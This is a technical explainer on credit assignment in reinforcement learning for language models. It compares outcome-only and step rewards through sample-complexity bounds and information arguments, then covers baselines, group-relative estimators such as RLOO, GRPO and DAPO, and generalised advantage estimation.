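The best achievable growth with step rewards is H√(SAK). Both this and the bound for totals grow as √K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero either way. The coefficient is much larger with totals, but part of the gap comes from approximations that keep the computation manageable, and Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of it is necessary. They also note that plain policy gradients can need a number of episodes exponential in H when good behaviour is hard to find. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) replaced the total with a single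 good-or-bad label. They showed that efficient learning is still possible if the labels follow a statistical model of a known form.

These algorithms collect their own data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only its total. Their method splits the data in half. It uses the first half to fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals as nearly as possible. It then fills in step rewards for the second half and hands the result to any existing algorithm that expects them. With n recorded episodes, the fitting adds an error of order

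H^(3/2) √(C/n)

to whatever error that algorithm makes anyway. For an error of ε, this means about H³C/ε² episodes. The result assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and lies between 0 and 1, that the true reward function is among the candidates considered, and that the data cover the steps of every policy the algorithm might choose.

The hundred-choice task shows why coverage of the steps is enough. Suppose the fitted contribution of question h is off by e_h, upwards for one answer and downwards for the other. When coin flips choose the answers, these errors are independent, and the squared error of the predicted total averages e₁² + … + e₁₀₀². If the fit predicts totals with a typical error of 0.1, that sum is 0.01. Even if a new policy chooses answers whose errors all have the same sign, the error in its total is at most √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Moving from coin flips to the new policy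 therefore multiplies the error by at most √H, or 10, although the data contain none of the new policy's episodes. Jia and colleagues proved a result of this kind for tasks whose steps depend on one another.

They conclude that any practical gap between outcome and step supervision probably comes from the algorithms, since the two are equally difficult statistically up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can still be large. At H = 100, a factor of H³ is a million, so their theorem rules out an exponential penalty but doesn't show that the penalty is small.

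### The price of one label per episode

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined the power of H in the number of episodes needed. They also work with recorded episodes, but they let each step earn between 0 and 1, so totals run up to H. Their algorithm fits step rewards and the value of a policy together, and judges each policy by a pessimistic estimate that fits the data, so the data need to cover only the best policy. They prove that order H⁴C/ε² episodes suffice and that no algorithm can improve on order H⁴/ε². Earlier work had put the minimum for step rewards at order H³/ε². By this comparison, replacing the step rewards with one label per episode raises the minimum number of episodes by a factor of H.

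The tasks used to prove the lower bound resemble the hundred-choice example. Each has H two-way choices, nothing the learner does affects later situations, and coin flips produced the data. At each choice, one answer is worth (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, for some small Δ. The recorded label is even less informative than a total, because it is either 0 or H, with probabilities chosen so that its average equals the true total.

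A single answer shifts the average label by Δ, while the label has a standard deviation of about H/2, so detecting the shift takes on the order of (H/Δ)² episodes. A learner that can't detect it gets a sizeable share of the answers wrong, which lowers its return by about HΔ. This loss is comparable to ε when Δ is about ε/H, so the number of episodes needed is on the order of H⁴/ε².

Some of these extra episodes are needed because the label is crude, not because it combines the steps. If each answer produced a random 0 or 1 and the label were their exact sum, the variance of the label would be about H/4 instead of H²/4, and order H³/ε² episodes would be enough. A learner that saw every 0 and 1 would need only order H²/ε². On this task, learning therefore takes a factor of H² more episodes with the crude label than with step rewards, and a factor of H more with the exact total. Ren and Xie's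 single factor of H comes from comparing the hardest tasks under each kind of feedback, which are different tasks.

### When the algorithm collects its own episodes

When a language model learns by trial and error rather than from a fixed record, its current policy determines what data come next. For this setting, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace C with *coverability*, C_cov, the coverage ratio of the best data set that anyone could have assembled in advance for all the policies under consideration. C_cov is 2 for the hundred-choice task. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a measure of how many reward and value functions it has to consider. This guarantee is within about a factor of H of the one for a comparable algorithm that receives step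 rewards.

The algorithm is optimistic: of the rewards and values that fit the totals seen so far, it picks those with the highest predicted return and tries the corresponding policy. For each h from 1 to H, it runs that policy once for the first h steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy.

Fitting the rewards and the values together is essential. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which an algorithm that first fits the rewards and then plans with them never finds the best policy. The task has two steps, and only the second choice matters. The first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. The algorithm's candidate models include a false one in which the first step earns nothing and the second earns 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both the true and false models predict a total of 0.39 for action 2. If the algorithm adopts the false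 model, it keeps choosing action 2 and getting the total it predicted. It never tries action 1, which would earn 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38. If the algorithm observed the first step's reward separately, the difference between 0.20 and the predicted zero would immediately show that the model was wrong.

The exponents in these papers are not directly comparable because the papers scale rewards differently. An error of 1 is the whole range if the total reward is at most 1, but only 1% of the range if the total can reach H = 100. Writing the error as a fraction η of the largest possible total puts the results in the same units.

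| Result | Data | Largest total | Episodes for error ε | Episodes for error η, as a fraction of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, outcome labels | Recorded | 1 | H³C/ε² | H³C/η² |
| Chen and colleagues, outcome labels | Collected while learning | 1 | C_cov H³/ε² | C_cov H³/η² |
| Ren and Xie, outcome labels | Recorded | H | H⁴C/ε² | H²C/η² |
| Minimum for step rewards, on the scale of Ren and Xie | Recorded | H | H³/ε² | H/η² |

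Of the three bounds, the one with the highest printed exponent becomes the lowest for outcome labels. But the last column does not rank the algorithms, because the bounds use different limits on reward. Capping only the total at 1 lets a single step receive the entire reward, whereas Ren and Xie's scaling limits each step to 1/H of the largest total.

Both groups extend their results to feedback in which a person says only which of two episodes is better. The bounds keep the same power of H, but their constants depend on how the person's preferences are modelled. In Ren and Xie's bound, the constants grow exponentially with the range of possible total rewards if the person's judgements are equally sharp across that range, because comparing a very good episode with a very bad one gives a predictable answer.

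### Totals that hide the answer

Chen and colleagues also constructed a task with only two steps in which outcome-only learning is hopeless. The environment hides a direction v in a space of d dimensions, one of a very large set of candidates. At the first step the policy picks a candidate, a. Let ⟨a,v⟩ measure how well a lines up with v. It is 1 when a equals v and at most some threshold b, below 1, for every other candidate. The rewards are

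first step: ⅓ [1 + ⟨a,v⟩ + max(0, ⟨a,v⟩ − b)]

second step: ⅓ [1 − ⟨a,v⟩]

The second reward depends on the alignment in a straight line, so a learner that sees it can work out v from a moderate number of guesses, much as one can locate a point from its distances to known landmarks. About d²/ε² episodes are enough. In the total, however, the two alignment terms cancel:

total: ⅔ + ⅓ max(0, ⟨a,v⟩ − b)

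The average total is exactly ⅔ for every candidate except v, so the learner can't tell whether a wrong guess was close and can only try the candidates one by one. The number of candidates grows exponentially with d. With the threshold at ⅔, the construction allows about 640 million candidates at d = 100.

This doesn't contradict the favourable online bound, because coverability is enormous in this task. No data set of reasonable size could include every candidate often enough. Step rewards let a learner succeed anyway by exploiting the reward's simple form, but adding the two rewards destroys that form. Only a contrived reward would make the useful parts cancel exactly. The step rewards also contain knowledge of v that the developer or the environment would have to supply.

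An all-or-nothing score is a more familiar case in which the outcome doesn't show which choices were wrong. Plain REINFORCE needed about 5 × 10³⁰ episodes for 100 choices at even odds, and Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes also grows exponentially for other algorithms. If the choices in the data were made by coin flips and only a perfect episode scores 1, each failed episode rules out just one of the 2^H sequences that could be correct. Any algorithm that comes within 1/8 of the best return on average needs at least about 2^(H−2) episodes, or 3 × 10²⁹ at H = 100. The data cover the individual steps as well as in the easy version, with C equal to 2, but this no longer helps because the outcome is the product of the step results rather than their sum.

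The bound depends heavily on which policy produced the data. If the policy answered each question correctly 99 percent of the time, 37 percent of the episodes would succeed, and a single success would reveal the whole answer sheet. Ren and Xie also identify scoring rules between a plain sum and all-or-nothing for which a polynomial number of episodes is enough. Under all of these rules, a change in one step's reward still noticeably changes the outcome and the value estimates that the algorithm builds from it.

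### Bits per episode

Information theory gives a simpler way to see both the modest penalty and the impossible one. The information in a pass-or-fail result, for a policy that passes with probability q, is at most

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The formula reaches its maximum of 1 bit at q = 0.5 and falls as the result becomes easier to predict. It gives 0.47 bits at a 10 percent success rate and only 0.08 at 1 percent. Mehta and colleagues' coding model had an average success rate of 31 percent before training, so it would get up to 0.89 bits from a pass-or-fail result on a task of average difficulty.

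Learning the right answers to 100 questions with no prior knowledge takes 100 bits. Step rewards provide all 100 in one episode. If the reward is instead the number of correct answers, which has a standard deviation of 5 across episodes, each episode provides about 4.4 bits, so any algorithm needs at least about 23 episodes. Solving the linear equations took about 100 episodes. With all-or-nothing scoring and even odds on each answer, an episode provides about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ bits, so learning all the answers takes about 10³⁰ episodes, which agrees with the lower bound from Ren and Xie's proof.

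Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token is one of up to about 100,000 possibilities, so it provides at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits per token once the model is good at predicting text. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail result, the model might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks models could do in 2025, Ord guesses a million tokens per episode. Overall, Ord estimates that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per unit of computing by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

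Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the maximum from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others, and the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of very little use. Partial credit could raise the limit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score. The estimate compares outcome rewards only with text prediction, so it doesn't show how they compare with rewards for the steps of the same episode.

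A small experiment supports the point about partial credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a language model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to answer questions with a search tool under three outcome-only rewards. One rewarded only an exact match with the right answer, and the other two gave partial credit. After equal amounts of training, the exact-match reward produced the worst model in all three repetitions, even when the models were scored on exact matches. Average scores ranged from 0.271 to 0.307, up from 0.092 before training. The paper suggests that partial credit helped by spreading out the scores of attempts at the same question, but it does not establish this. The evidence also comes from only one model trained on one set of questions.

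### Few bits, but aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning improves language models quickly, even though pass-or-fail results provide far less information than pre-training does. One explanation is that most of the information in pre-training is irrelevant to any given task. To predict the next token of a solved mathematics problem, a model must learn the author's phrasing and layout as well as the mathematics. The information in a pass-or-fail result all concerns success, so a model that already knows the language and most of the mathematics may need only a little of it to use that knowledge reliably. A randomly initialised policy needs much more, which may help explain why reinforcement learning was so slow for systems that learned video games from scratch.

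Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* and report an experiment. They froze all of the roughly 7.6 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, added 13 adjustable numbers, and trained only those, with a reward for a correct final answer. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of the 13 numbers across the network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

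Training covered 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts each time, for a total of 90,000 graded answers and at most 90,000 bits. The 13 adjustable numbers can have stored no more than one bit for every 430 or so answers. The shortage of bits that Ord describes was real but did not limit this training run. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, which contain many more bits, accuracy reached only 83 percent. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that, over repeated attempts, helpful features of an answer tend to go with high rewards, while irrelevant features average out. A worked solution doesn't show which features help, so the model has to absorb everything in it.

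Training here brought out an ability that the model mostly had already. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more adjustable numbers for the same task. The size of the required change also varied among Qwen models. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 196 adjustable numbers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87 percent of the improvement from full training, but gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had more to gain, about 29 percent.

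Evidence on the largest models is weaker. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates from published charts for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models that raising the score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning, or about 100 times as much computing per answer if the model is instead allowed to think longer. Ord regards the poor return from reinforcement learning as consistent with the shortage of information. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lack numbers. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. If changing the algorithm can do that with the same rewards, the slope can't directly measure how much information the rewards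 contain.

### A multiple of the horizon, or no practical number

When the outcome is the sum of contributions from the steps and the data cover good behaviour at each step, the theorems suggest that the number of extra episodes needed grows as a modest power of the horizon H, often a single factor of H. For a coding agent that takes 100 to 150 steps, a factor of H would mean about a hundred times as many episodes in the worst case. The total number of labels would be the same, because an episode with step rewards needs H labels and an episode with only an outcome reward needs one. On Ren and Xie's comparison, a developer who pays people to grade the work would therefore save nothing on labelling by grading every step, but would save a great deal of computing.

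The exponential cases arise when nearly everything the policy might do leads to the same outcome. These cases require too many episodes to run in practice, so the developer needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, a score that gives credit for partial success, or information from within the episode.

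## Baselines: subtracting the expected result

A score of 52 out of 100 is good for a policy that averages 50 but poor for one that averages 90. Plain REINFORCE ignores the policy's average and multiplies every eligibility by the raw score, so a score of 48 makes all the choices in an episode more likely, almost as strongly as a score of 52 does. A *baseline* is a number, usually the policy's average score, that the algorithm subtracts from the raw score before multiplying. With a baseline of 50, a score of 48 makes the episode's choices less likely.

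### Why the subtraction is safe

Let b be the baseline for an action a in situation s. The expected update is then

E[(R − b) ∇log π(a|s)] = E[R ∇log π(a|s)] − b E[∇log π(a|s)]

The last term is zero because eligibilities average to zero over the policy's own actions, so the expected gradient is the same for every b. This holds as long as b does not depend on the action. It may depend on the situation, including everything that happened earlier in the episode. The algorithm can leave out rewards from before the action for the same reason that the last term is zero.

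Williams knew that baselines cause no bias but found no basis for choosing one over another. The basis, as later work showed, is variance.

### The baseline with the least variance

The variance of the estimate is E[(∇log π)² (R − b)²] minus the squared gradient, and only the first term depends on b. Setting its slope to zero gives

b* = E[(∇log π)² R] / E[(∇log π)²]

This is an average of the return in which episodes count in proportion to the squared eligibility of the action. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this formula and showed that any other constant b adds

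E[(∇log π)²] (b − b*)²

to the variance. The plain average return is therefore not always the best choice, and it can be worse than no baseline at all. Suppose a logistic policy takes action A with probability 0.9 and action B otherwise, and that A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The average return is 0.9. The rare action has the larger eligibility, so b* gives it more weight and comes out at 0.1. With b = 0.1, both actions give an estimate of exactly 0.09, the true gradient, and the variance is zero. With no baseline the variance is 0.0009, and with the average return as the baseline it is 0.0576.

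Peter Dayan found this rule for two actions in 1990, and in his experiments it worked better than the average. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Weaver and Tao proved that, for tasks that continue indefinitely, the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their test on a three-state system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99.

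In a long episode, a single action usually has little effect on the return, so its squared eligibility is nearly independent of the return. Greensmith and colleagues found that the average return is a good baseline under this condition. In the hundred-choice task at p = 0.9, the average score is 90 and the best baseline for any one choice is 89.2. Using 90 instead raises the variance from 0.80 to 0.86. *Variance Reduction For Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* likewise finds that the expected return usually does about as well as the optimal baseline, although the optimal one can be arbitrarily better in special cases.

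The average is also much easier to compute, because the optimal baseline requires the size of the eligibility for each sampled action. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2021), in *Coordinate-wise Control Variates for Deep Policy Gradients*, gave each policy parameter its own baseline. This reduced the variance and improved learning on simulated control tasks, but it requires a network with one output per policy parameter, which is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. Besides changing the variance, the baseline affects how soon a policy commits to one action.

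### The hundred choices with a baseline

At p = 1/2, the squared eligibility in the hundred-choice task is always 1/4, so the average score of 50 is exactly the optimal baseline. Let D be the luck of the other 99 choices, meaning the amount by which their total exceeds its average of 49.5. After the subtraction, the score is 1/2 + D if the choice in question was right and −1/2 + D if it was wrong. Multiplying by the eligibility, which is +1/2 or −1/2, gives

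ĝ = 1/4 ± D/2

The variance of D is 99/4, so

Var(ĝ) = (H − 1)/16

which is about 6.2, down from 631. Estimating the slope to within half its size now takes about 400 episodes instead of 40,400. The noise-to-signal ratio falls from H² + H − 1 to H − 1, so the baseline removes a whole factor of the horizon.

Subtracting the average score also removes most of the increase in the ratio as the system gets better at the task. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ratio rises only from 99 to 106 with this baseline, whereas it rose almost ninefold without one.

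If each choice earned its own reward, a baseline of 1/2 would make every estimate exactly 1/4, so one episode would be enough. All the remaining variance under the outcome-only reward therefore comes from D. A baseline fixed before the episode can't remove this variance, because the policy has not yet made the other choices. A learned critic can remove part of it by updating its prediction of the return as the episode proceeds.

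### When success is rare

A baseline helps much less when the policy rarely earns a pass-or-fail reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the policy passes with probability q, the average squared reward is q. Subtracting the average reward reduces this to q(1 − q), which is a fraction q lower. The average squared size of the update falls by the same fraction, as long as the squared eligibility is unrelated to the result. The reduction is 90 percent for a policy that passes 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent for one that passes 1 percent of the time.

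When the hundred choices earn a reward only if all of them are right, and each is right 90 percent of the time, even the best baseline reduces the variance by only about three parts in a million. The algorithm still needs about 150,600 episodes, because a baseline does not produce more successes.

An image-classification experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a similar result. A network earned a reward of 1 for classifying an image correctly and 0 otherwise. Starting from a low success rate, REINFORCE with a standard baseline made no meaningful progress, even with very many attempts per image. The same kind of network improved steadily with ordinary supervised training.

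### Baselines that depend on the action

If a baseline could also predict the effect of the action itself, it might cancel more of the noise. Such a baseline, φ(s,a), no longer averages out, so the algorithm has to add back what it removed:

ĝ = (R − φ(s,a)) ∇log π(a|s) + ∇E[φ(s,a)]

The expectation in the last term is over the policy's actions in situation s. *Action-Dependent Control Variates for Policy Optimization via Stein's Identity* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to compute the correction for a broad class of functions φ, and reported much lower variance and faster learning on simulated robots. Several other groups reported similar gains.

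*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) disputed the explanation for these gains. It split the variance into the same three parts that Cheng and colleagues used a year later. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the choice of action, which an ordinary baseline has already reduced considerably. In measurements on a simulated humanoid using full returns, the variance from later events was much larger than what remained from the choice of action. In the hundred-choice task at p = 1/2, none of the variance from the choice itself remains once the algorithm subtracts 50.

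Tucker and colleagues used a critic to reduce the noise from later events. With that critic, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones they could learn were no better than learned baselines that ignored the action.

They then examined the published code. Q-Prop's code rescaled the main term of the estimate but not the correction, which biased the estimate. When both terms were rescaled in the same way, Q-Prop lost its advantage over an ordinary baseline. Liu and colleagues had reported variance reductions of up to a millionfold, but they had compared their method with a poorly trained critic and no separate baseline. An ordinary baseline achieved a similar reduction. Their code also fitted the baseline to the same episodes it was then used to evaluate. A flexible enough network can memorise the results of those episodes, so subtracting the baseline leaves nothing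 to learn from. Liu and colleagues had considered the resulting bias negligible in practice, but in the re-examination the biased version did best on the humanoid and was unstable on another simulated robot.

Some of the reported improvements in learning were real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. Tucker and colleagues got a more consistent improvement simply by making the ordinary value prediction account for the time left in the episode. They suggest that action-dependent baselines could still help where a single action, such as a step off a cliff, can decide the result.

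### Comparing several answers to one question

When a language model's questions vary widely in difficulty, the average reward across all of them is a poor baseline. Suppose the model passes half of its questions 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 leaves a mean squared reward of 0.25, while subtracting each question's own pass rate leaves 0.09.

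One way to get a baseline for each question is to train a critic, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences. The critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so it greatly increases the memory and computing required. Another way is to have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt.

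Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this idea to language models using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a method from 2019. For k answers to one question, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the average reward of the other k − 1:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards)/(k − 1)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. For a correct answer, the other seven include one success, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. For an incorrect answer, the other seven include two successes, so its advantage is −2/7, or about −0.29. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the answer, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. But seven answers give only a rough estimate of the average reward, which adds some noise. In the hundred-choice task, this raises the variance per episode from 6.2 to about 7.1.

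In tests on summarising posts and holding helpful conversations, RLOO consistently did better than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that pretrained models need less variance reduction than policies trained from scratch, because they concentrate probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. The tests involved single answers rather than long tasks with many rounds of action, so they do not show that critics are unnecessary for coding agents.

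*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the other main method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

Including the answer's own reward breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by (k − 1)/k, or 7/8 for a group of eight, which a slightly larger step size offsets. With two correct answers out of eight, the differences from the mean are 0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for incorrect ones, exactly 7/8 of the RLOO advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives 1.73 and −0.58.

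### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The division gives every group advantages of a similar size, but it also changes what training maximises. For a question with pass rate p, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, GRPO therefore multiplies the gradient of p by

1/√(p(1 − p))

This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 10 at 1 percent or 99 percent, so a small gain in pass rate counts about five times as much at those extremes as it does at 50 percent. Researchers call this the difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives its exact form by showing that GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average pass rate p.

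If seven of eight answers in a group are right, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the wrong answer's advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. In an evenly split group, it changes a wrong answer's advantage only from −0.5 to −1.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. It also removes GRPO's division of each answer's contribution by its length. Dividing by length reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing excessively during training and made incorrect answers much shorter.

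However, giving more weight to hard questions may be desirable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for this, and maximises the average of log p. This multiplies the gradient of p by 1/p, which favours hard questions without also favouring easy ones. The basic estimate of this gradient is the average eligibility of the successful answers, which is the sum of their S_i divided by K, where S_i is the eligibility of the whole of answer i and K of the N answers succeed.

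An ordinary baseline does not fit here, because K depends on every answer, including the one that the algorithm is judging. The paper instead subtracts the average eligibility of all N answers, which has an expected value of zero:

ĝ = Σ (r_i/K − 1/N) S_i

Here r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The result is the same as subtracting the group mean and dividing by that mean instead of the standard deviation. A baseline is a kind of *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that an algorithm subtracts to reduce noise. In groups of eight, the three rules give each right and wrong answer these advantages.

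| Correct answers | Dr. GRPO: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong | Maximum likelihood: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 / −0.13 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 7 / −1 |
| 2 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 3 / −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.13 / −0.88 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.14 / −1 |

The practical version skips groups with no correct answer, which slightly changes the expected gradient. A finite group also only approximates the factor 1/p. With eight answers per group, a question with a pass rate of 1 percent gets a factor of about 6.8 instead of 100. Larger groups therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

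On a maze task with a small network, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results from this method with 4 attempts per maze than from RLOO with 128. On mathematics problems with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests. Subtracting the control variate generally reduced the variance, especially in small groups. But because RLOO also has a baseline, the advantage over it suggests that the gains come mainly from how the method weights questions.

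### Groups that teach nothing

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and GRPO's formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happens to 43 percent of groups at a pass rate of either 10 or 90 percent, but to only about 5 percent of groups at a pass rate of 31 percent. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so a batch of fixed size contains fewer useful comparisons and its gradient becomes noisier.

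*DAPO* (2025) deals with this through *dynamic sampling*, which discards uniform groups and tries more questions until the batch is full. Training reached the same performance in fewer updates. Counting updates hides some of the cost, though, since the model also has to write the discarded answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that there may be five times as many rounds of sampling as updates. It also calculates the cost of answering one question repeatedly until there is at least one success and one failure. The expected number of answers is

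1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

which is 3 at a pass rate of 50 percent, about 10 at 10 percent and 100 at 1 percent.

Discarding groups also removes most of the hardest questions, which are often the ones the developer most wants the model to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives hard questions more attempts, which raises the chance of finding a success to compare with the failures. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that, on hard questions, dynamic sampling increases the average size of the advantage much more for wrong answers than for right ones, because most wrong answers were in the discarded groups, where their advantage was zero. The paper concludes that the model learns to avoid particular wrong answers more than to repeat rare right ones. But the advantages within each remaining group still add up to zero, so the total push against wrong answers is no larger than the total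 push towards right ones.

Experimental results are also mixed. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), with groups of eight, dynamic sampling hindered further improvement after about 75 training steps and substantially increased the computation required.

### The usual estimators in 2026

Work on language models published in 2026 mostly uses group comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, presents Dr. GRPO, DAPO and RLOO as the main variants of GRPO. Some papers still use the original GRPO formula. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to use tools in mathematics and keeps the division by the standard deviation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLOO and GRPO differ in practice mainly in whether they limit the size of each policy change and in how they penalise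 drifting from the original model.

In their standard form, all these methods still give every step of an episode the same credit. If two of a coding agent's eight attempts succeed, Dr. GRPO assigns +0.75 to every step of those two, including any mistakes the agent later had to repair.

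## Advantage estimation: finding the steps that mattered

To distinguish a mistake from the step that repaired it, an algorithm needs an estimate of how the chance of success changed at each step. The traditional way to get one is to train a *critic*, a second learned function that predicts the remaining return from any point in an episode.

Suppose a coding agent with a pass-or-fail reward has a 31 percent chance of success when it starts. It reproduces the bug, which raises the chance to 50 percent. It then deletes a file that another feature needs, which lowers the chance to 5 percent. The attempt fails, and the agent receives a single reward of zero. A critic that tracked these chances would record a gain of 19 percentage points for reproducing the bug and a loss of 45 for the deletion, so the algorithm could encourage the first action and discourage the second.

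### Value, advantage and prediction error

The *value* of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from that situation onward under the current policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the policy first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive when the action is better than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that multiplying each eligibility by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

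The simplest estimate is the critic's *one-step prediction error*. Without discounting, it is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at step t. Under an outcome-only reward, r_t is zero until the end, so δ_t is just the change in the critic's prediction from one step to the next. At the last step, it is the actual score minus the last prediction. If the critic is exact, δ_t equals the advantage on average.

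Training on finished episodes adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed. With an outcome-only reward, every situation in an episode has the same target, the final score. The critic can learn that one situation is better than another only because the two lead to different scores across many episodes. It therefore has no information beyond the outcomes, but it lets the algorithm apply the results of earlier episodes to the individual steps of a new one.

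### Generalised advantage estimation

An algorithm can rely on the critic's prediction immediately after an action, or it can wait and see what happens. Adding up the first k prediction errors from step t gives an estimate that uses k steps of real experience and then the critic's prediction for the rest. *Generalised advantage estimation* takes a weighted average of these estimates for every k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. Schulman and colleagues show that the average simplifies to

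Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is R − V(s_t), the actual score minus the critic's prediction before the action. The critic serves as an ordinary baseline that depends on the situation, so even a bad critic can't bias the update. But the estimate includes the randomness of every later step.

At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so the randomness of later steps no longer affects the estimate, but the estimate depends entirely on the critic. Values between 0 and 1 give less weight to prediction errors that arrive later. With λ = 0.95, an error 10 steps after the action has a weight of 0.60, and an error 50 steps after it has a weight of 0.08.

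Schulman and colleagues also use the discount factor to reduce variance. Discounting biases the update however accurate the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 biases it only when the critic is inaccurate. Consistent with this, the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best discount factor.

They tested the method on balancing a pole and on simulated robots that learned to run or stand up. Values of λ between about 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly because of its bias. On the standing task, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. The robots received a reward at every time step, such as a reward for forward speed, so these results don't show which λ is best when the only reward comes at the end.

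### The hundred choices with an exact critic

In the hundred-choice task at p = 1/2, the exact value after some of the choices is the number right so far plus half the number still to come. Each right choice raises it by 1/2 and each wrong one lowers it by 1/2. With n choices still to come after the one in question, the estimated slope for that choice has variance

Var(ĝ) = (λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ²ⁿ)/16

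The table compares this with the fixed baseline of 50. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the slope for the first choice to within half its size.

| Method | Variance, first choice | Variance, average over all choices | Episodes needed, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 50 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 400 |
| Exact critic, λ = 1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 400 |
| Exact critic, λ = 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 37 |
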